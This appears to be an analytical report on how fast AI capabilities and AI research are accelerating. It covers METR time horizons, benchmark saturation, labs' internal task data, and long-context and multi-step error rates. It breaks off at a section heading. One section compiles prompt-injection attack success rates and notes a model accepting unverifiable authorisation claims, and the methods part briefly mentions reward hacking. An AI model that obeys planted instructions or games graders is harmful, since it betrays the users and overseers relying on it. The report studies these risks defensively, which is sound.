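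Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for earlier automation, since AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. On self-sustaining acceleration, he examines three links in the feedback loop:

- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate improvement in models seems to have produced a large increase in labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
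- **From more labour to more effective research.** Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of compute for experiments. This counts against economists who expected a shortage of compute to cancel out extra labour almost at once, but the shortage could still appear later.
- **From more research to better models.** This link looks a little stronger too. Some of the recent acceleration happened because progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not because labs put in more effort.

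The last point is also a problem for Cotra's calculation. If new methods made advances easier to find, Anthropic needed less extra labour to double its pace, and AI's contribution was smaller than the calculation implies.

Davidson concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely but is far from inevitable. He also expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast even if the speedup never compounds, and thinks society couldn't handle that. His seems the better reading of the evidence, because a single doubling can show that AI now speeds up research but not whether the next doubling will come sooner.

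### Capability is not intent, access or deployment

A capable model does no harm if it refuses dangerous requests, if dangerous people can't access it, or if nobody uses it. High capability therefore doesn't always mean high risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

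People who put capability first can answer that they are describing what could happen rather than what probably will. Intent and access can also change quickly. Thieves could copy a model's weights, or a new jailbreak could get past its safeguards overnight, while the model's abilities would remain. According to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Research automation is the clearest example, since an unreleased model can help to build its successor.

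These are good reasons to measure capability first, but they don't make capability the best measure of risk. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, nothing else about it matters much. METR (2026) used this argument in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work. Capability alone becomes a less informative measure of risk as models improve, because the risk from a model that can do the work depends mostly on how it behaves, who controls it and how well the safeguards hold.

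The choice of which capability to measure also matters. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals, and METR acknowledges that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that results on real tasks in AI companies' internal data fall far short of what benchmark trends suggest.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% attribution to AI or the finding of no bottlenecks. Brinsa argues that this is the real story, because the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

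Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the information was commercially sensitive. The concern is also reasonable on safety grounds, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the race worse. But withholding the details also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, as it was about to sell shares.

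METR could reveal where the redactions were and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Besides its criticism in May, it wrote that the company's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", a point that an assessor trying to please Anthropic would probably have left out. By METR's calculation, one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97, which the public version had described as less than two.

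METR isn't fully independent. It needs the labs' permission for this kind of work, and it says that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague review that person's work. The public can reasonably treat the doubling as a credible expert judgment, but not as a reproduced result. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs share sensitive measures only with auditors or selected government officials, which would allow more checking without publishing secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

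### Harms that are already here

Focusing on future capability can also divert attention from present harms, because regulators, journalists and donors have limited time and money. A threshold for catastrophe does not help people who lose money to an AI-assisted scam or follow a chatbot's bad advice. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement and investigating AI incidents. It is hard to know whether any of that money would otherwise have gone to more immediate problems.

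Some present harms do grow with capability. Chan and colleagues point out that faster progress could put people out of work before they can retrain, so measuring the pace of AI research may give governments some warning. This argument is much weaker for harms that don't need a frontier model. A cheap model from last year can write a convincing scam, and governments have to count victims to learn how often this happens, because capability tests don't measure it.

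## How fast capability is growing, on benchmarks and in real work

Most public estimates of how fast AI is improving come from tests that software can grade. In 2026, labs and outside researchers also published data on how models do at real jobs. Models are improving at both, but they perform much better on the tests.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks report a percentage of questions answered correctly, which tells an employer little about what work a model could take over. METR's time horizon instead expresses difficulty as the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

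1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. Where there are no reliable human times, METR relies on an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for reward hacking and correct the scores.
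3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

In an analysis from March 2026, METR gives a formula for the curve that simplifies to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

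Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. A $\beta$ of about 0.6 fits both figures, since $12 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6}$ is about 1.2 hours. The same curve predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed at 91% of 15-minute tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. So it can do some tasks that take a person a full day, but it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about an hour. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were only about five times shorter than the 50% ones.

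A 12-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project, so an employee who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

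### Doubling times since 2019

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models at the time had horizons of around 50 minutes. Ord's half-life argument uses data from the same paper.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates after expanding the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Estimates rose for recent models and fell for older ones, which made recent growth look faster. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, for example, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

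| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (interval 162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run figure didn't change, partly because METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models. The figures for recent years depend heavily on the starting date and the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two columns don't measure exactly the same thing.

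In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months (110 days), or grow about tenfold in a year. This is between January's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it supports the case that growth is much faster than it was before 2023. It doesn't show that growth has sped up or slowed down since January.

### How firm the estimates are

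The time horizon of any one strong model is very uncertain. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

METR's March analysis tried other reasonable choices and found that most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models:

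- **The curve.** Other types of curve cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.
- **The tasks.** Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, although other models' horizons mostly changed by 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.
- **The human times.** METR's estimates of task length are often wrong by a factor of three or four. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

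With a logistic curve, a model's 50% horizon can also change because of tasks much shorter than the horizon itself, and can even fall when the model does better on them. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which extended it further into long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper.

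The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, even though a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If all of METR's human times are double what they should be, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the doubling time stays the same.

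An error that varies with task length would matter more. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and recent growth look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

Some evidence also suggests that the time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's revised data, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour. Models therefore passed through this easier range between early 2023 and early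 2025, which probably explains some of the fast growth measured since 2023.

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong essay, makes the broader objection that a steady doubling follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, given that METR mostly adds models likely to set records and that developers are trying to improve on this kind of task. The point about developers is good, but the curve alone can't set the pace. If labs stopped releasing models that solved more of the tasks, the horizon would stop growing whatever curve METR used.

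Horizons vary so much between kinds of work that a single one for "AI" would be meaningless. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no area where progress was clearly slower than exponential. These results are from July 2025 and predate most of the models in this debate.

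### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with automated tests that check whether the model's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which made scores too high. Many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low.

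These faults matter most when scores are high. When models solve 30% of the problems, a few broken tests hardly affect the ranking. When they solve nearly all of the fair ones, the differences between their scores mostly reflect how well they remember the answers or guess what a faulty test requires. At that point, a flat score or a small rise doesn't show whether progress has stopped or continued.

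METR's tasks have also begun to be too easy to measure the newest models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. Estimates of several days for a recent model's horizon are therefore extrapolations, unless they come from the longer tasks METR added in November.

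### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also included new tasks that software can't easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a story in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

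METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Yet METR employees reportedly considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being good enough for METR to use. The grades deserve more weight because they are METR's own words, while the claim about usefulness is a paraphrase. They suggest that models have improved considerably in a year but still don't design evaluations well enough to replace a METR researcher.

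METR's earlier tests of individual models fit this picture. On an open-ended research task in June, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5.1, its successor, a similar task and a benchmark of conceptual argument. METR (2026) then found that Mythos 5.2 substantially outperformed Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

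The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning needs a grader. Software can check a proof or a program thousands of times an hour, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree. The gap need not be permanent, since a lab could train models on human judgements or use other models as graders. But the same difficulty affects measurement, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

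### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the problem of units

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around worn-out tests by combining many of them. A mathematics index that Epoch AI built for comparison shows how such scales work. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, and assumes that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. If $a$ is 1, a model one unit above the question has a 73% chance. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

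A single overall score hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the main index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, while Fable scored 167.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the main index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the next six months. On every measure except WeirdML, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best fit was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved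 two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, including some that bend upwards, so the study can't settle whether progress is still accelerating or has moved to a faster steady pace.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that labs haven't trained for. But it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

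*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic problem that a benchmark reliably shows only which model is better, not how much better. One degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer's scale, but capability has no such unit. If the best models of three successive years score 100, 110 and 120, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores leaves the models in the same order, but the yearly gains become 2,100 and 2,300, so progress seems to accelerate.

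Epoch AI's scale is less arbitrary than that example, because a one-point gain always multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same amount. But equal changes in odds needn't be equally useful to a company or equally dangerous to the public. This problem also affects METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, because METR relied partly on a similar index. Claims of acceleration are most defensible when they measure something with its own unit, such as the share of an organisation's tasks that a model completes.

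### OpenAI's data on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks for its staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users, so the average success rate is a poor guide to either.

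These data are more relevant to AI research automation than any benchmark, because they cover work that OpenAI wanted done. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and its employees decide which tasks to give to agents. If they hand over harder tasks as models improve, the success rate could stay flat even though the models are getting better. The rate could also rise without any improvement in the model if employees learn which tasks suit an agent.

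### Naam's comparison of forecasts with internal data

Naam uses the internal data to argue that influential forecasts are wrong. Naam first estimates the METR horizon expected from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, this estimate is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data. The same comparison for Google's models gives a ratio of 41. With the forecasts in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the ratios are 111 and 114.

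The gap is even wider if the benchmark figure comes from the best available model instead of the same company's model. Naam's benchmark estimate for 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

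Naam responds to the objections that the index isn't the best measure to extrapolate from, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other labs, and that some tasks in the internal data may be impossible.

The objection to the index is partly valid, because METR's horizon covers software and related work, while the index also includes mathematics, Astra's strongest subject. Converting Astra's overall score into a software horizon therefore probably overstates that horizon. But Astra's software score was only two points below its overall score, so this seems unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap. Naam's estimates also depend on long extrapolations, because METR's older tasks couldn't measure horizons above 16 hours.

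A large lead for Anthropic could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own benchmark estimates. Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam reasonably calls on it to do so.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, perhaps because the request rests on a mistake or the agent lacks access to a file. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.6's does, its measured 80% horizon will be about three times too short. If 18% are impossible, the measured horizon will be about 46 times too short, which would account for the whole gap. At 20%, no agent could reach 80% success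 on tasks of any length.

The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. If 18% of tasks were impossible, the measured horizon would still be about half the true one. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests an internal 50% horizon of between two and three hours. Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, already had a benchmark horizon of about 12 hours in February. The benchmark horizon is therefore still at least four times the internal one at 50% success, and impossible tasks would explain about half of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

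Differences in whom the models are compared with could explain some of the rest. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to employees who know its systems, a task that takes them two hours might take one of METR's testers a day. Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real tasks that people can safely hand over, but the factors of 33 and 41 are poor measures of how much less capable the models are at work.

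### Whether models meet an employer's standard

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including graphic design and research project planning. Each task has a rubric listing what a result must contain to meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* with six models, including the two newest. None met the standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

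A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model could do 65% of the job. If a report meets two-thirds of the requirements, a person may still need to find and fix the remaining third, which could take nearly as long as writing the report. A partial score is also a poor measure of how fast models are improving if most of the value comes with the last few requirements. But an employee with a good first draft may finish much sooner than one without, and a test of whether a model can replace someone doesn't measure the time saved.

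Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance in real jobs. Benchmark designers tend to compare new models with older ones, not with people, and choose tasks that are easy to grade. Labs also sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Real work requires a model to gather context that the question doesn't include. METR has found a similar effect within programming. Agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software only checks whether it works.

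### Whether AI makes people faster

A model that can't replace an employee may still help one work faster. METR has tried to measure this speedup with randomised experiments, which give better evidence than surveys because developers often misjudge how much AI helps them.

In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

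METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before spent 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits spent 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on completion time.

However, METR (2026) considers these later figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many cases where AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

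METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoided most of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

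This is a large difference between models released only months apart, and it matters because speeding up a training script is part of AI research. But the result compares two AI models and does not show how fast people would have been without either. The task also had an easily measured goal, the kind on which models do best, and METR presents the work as an unpolished note on a pilot. It is reasonable evidence that newer models help more on this sort of engineering, but not that all research is now 1.8 times as fast as it was with Opus 4.6.

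### Which growth claims hold up at work

Data from real work support the benchmarks' growth rate better than the level of capability they show. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, a 2.9-fold increase in the odds of success, which METR's curve can convert into a doubling time. If $\beta$ is 0.6, as for Opus 4.6, the internal 50% horizon grew almost sixfold, doubling about every 2.8 months. If $\beta$ is 1, it doubled about every 4.6 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two. This rough calculation uses only two success rates and assumes that staff gave the agents a similar mix of tasks in both months, but it is evidence against the idea that capability is growing fast only on benchmarks.

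It also seems to conflict with Naam's finding of slow growth, though the two findings cover different periods and different success rates (Naam looked at 80%). If both are right, OpenAI's agents are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks some of the time, but only slowly becoming dependable on short ones. That would match the wide gap between the two horizons of Opus 4.6. Monthly data from several labs, with a fixed mix of tasks and the impossible ones removed, would show whether this is happening.

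There is good evidence that progress has accelerated in mathematics, programming and similar work. METR's grades show improvement over a year on tasks that depend on judgement, but two grades are too few to show acceleration. The internal data so far provide little support for forecasts that agents will soon do months or years of a researcher's work unaided.

Low reliability slows the adoption of AI in offices, but it gives much weaker protection against misuse. An employer usually needs a high success rate, because somebody has to find and repair every failure. A criminal who can keep trying, as with prompt injection, needs only a much lower one. The faster-growing 50% horizon is therefore more relevant to misuse.

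## Do longer context, tools and autonomy remove weaknesses or expose them?

A model's time horizon can grow because the model makes fewer mistakes, or because developers add tests and tools that catch its mistakes. Either way, total damage can still rise if people hand over work faster than the failure rate falls. Labs and outside testers now publish many failure rates, but hardly anyone publishes how often agents encounter the situations in which they fail. This makes it easier to find out whether a failure rate has fallen than whether the total damage has.

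### Finding everything in a long text

Researchers usually test a long context window by hiding several facts at different depths in a long, mostly irrelevant text and asking the model for all of them or for a particular one. They repeat the test with longer texts to see how recall changes. Hiding several facts makes the test much harder than hiding one. A model that finds any single fact 95% of the time will find all eight facts in a text only 66% of the time, if the misses are independent.

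*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early test of long context, gave models a question and up to 30 documents. Only one document contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position. Models did best when it came first or last and much worse when it was in the middle. At its worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered less accurately with the documents than without them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) made the search harder by hiding facts that shared almost no words with the question. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the length it could accept.

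Some of this weakness shrinks as models get bigger. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over a long conversation. When the researchers made all the earlier answers correct, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion weights stayed nearly perfect. However, a hundred short turns contain much less text than a million tokens.

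Surge AI created GDP.pdf, a more realistic test that uses 100 professional documents with 4,592 pages in total. A good answer has to combine evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, and the main score counts a task only if the model meets all its criteria. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%.

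These scores understate how well the models did, because a model gets credit for a document only if it meets all of the criteria, and there are about 13 per document. If a model had the same independent chance of meeting each one, Astra's score would mean that it met 92% of them, and Fable's that it met 90%. The true figures are probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the hardest documents.

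Length isn't the main difficulty either. Leading models miss things in the documents even though these average 46 pages, only 2% or 3% of a million-token window. A window that size holds about 1,500 A4 pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, or 2,500 at Anthropic's rate. Some of the misses are probably mistakes in reading charts.

Newer models aren't always more thorough. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of answering questions about software, where it more often left out key facts.

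The weakness seems to have moved from finding one fact to collecting and combining all the relevant ones. It is unclear whether models still neglect the middle of a text, because an all-or-nothing score doesn't show where the missed evidence was. Longer windows also make omissions harder to catch. Someone who gives a model a 20-page contract can check what it left out, but few people will do that for 1,000 pages.

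### Fewer successful prompt injections, but no guarantee

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully prevented. Programmers can completely prevent SQL injection, an older kind of attack on databases, but language models have no firm boundary between commands and data. David C concluded that developers should aim to make prompt injection attacks rarer and less damaging.

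Like Hamiel, the agency mostly advises limiting the system around the model. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. The programmer Willison (2025) had already rejected the reply that no security measure is perfect, because the standard database defence works every time programmers apply it correctly, and fixing a mistake restores full protection.

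Published success rates have fallen sharply since then, at least for Anthropic's models. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, covers a benchmark of 19 scenarios that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), which also drew on a system card.

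| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | About 18% |
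| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% |

Only rates from the same test are comparable. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate in coding than the older Opus 4.6, but it probably faced a harder test. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Mythos Preview's rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection. But Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, so resistance to one kind of manipulation doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

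The results for Opus 4.6 also show that treating repeated attempts as independent exaggerates the danger from one determined attacker. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would reach a 79% success rate after eight attempts, but in the test they needed 200. Some situations probably resist nearly every attack, while others allow one to succeed within a few tries. Even with safeguards, however, more than half the attacks on the graphical interface eventually succeeded.

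A lower attack success rate can still lead to more harm if agents read more planted instructions, because the expected number of successful attacks is the number of planted instructions multiplied by the success rate. Suppose a company's agents read 100 planted instructions a month. About two would succeed at Opus 4.8's rate of 2.09%, and fewer than one at Fable 5's rate of 0.41%. But if the company trusts Fable 5 with 20 times as much work and its agents read 2,000 planted instructions, about eight would succeed. The company is worse off once exposure rises more than about fivefold, or sooner if it also gives its agents wider permissions, since each successful attack can then do more damage.

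On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate fell about 180-fold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so agents would have to encounter about 180 times as many planted instructions to cancel the improvement. That would be a large increase for one company, but not for the world as a whole if agents become common. Nobody publishes a count of these encounters, so we can't tell whether the total number of successful attacks has risen or fallen. Each attempt is much less likely to succeed, but there is still no equivalent of the database fix.

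### How a model's own errors lead to more errors

An agent that works for hours without supervision has to carry out many steps correctly. Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan or because they make mistakes while following a plan. Their test removed the need for planning and knowledge. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one or more words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

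All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect record after 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%, so the model's accuracy must have fallen as the conversation went on.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that a model's own mistakes were partly to blame. To test this, they rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. This makes sense for a system that learned to continue text in the most likely way, since a record full of mistakes will probably continue with more mistakes. Bigger models did better in long conversations but still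 showed self-conditioning.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models tested. When they reasoned before answering, they were just as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. One possible cause is that reinforcement learning trained them to get the right result rather than to continue the text. Another is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped non-reasoning models, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

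The study also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. If all steps are equally hard and errors are independent, the results for reasoning models imply the following accuracy per step.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
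| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 could handle 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task that models can finish is still growing fast. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" uses the same formula as LeCun's argument that errors doom language models, but reaches the opposite conclusion.

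The test is artificial. A model can add numbers in any order, so it doesn't have to work step by step, and a calculator could do the whole task. Still, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three more realistic tests of agents. They describe their results as observations about current models, not as inherent properties of transformers.

Later evidence doesn't settle whether the reasoning agents of 2026 are free of the effect. A longer context or harder late steps could also explain the rising failure rates in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. Real agents keep a record of their actions, unlike the Qwen3 models, which had their reasoning deleted. If an agent writes a false conclusion into its notes, deleting the rest of its history won't remove it.

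Accuracy per step has improved, and the growing time horizons METR has measured are consistent with this. But when an agent works autonomously, nobody is there to correct a mistake in the fifth step before the agent builds another hundred steps on it. The same error rate therefore does more damage in a long unsupervised job than in a conversation.

### Why some models guess much more than others

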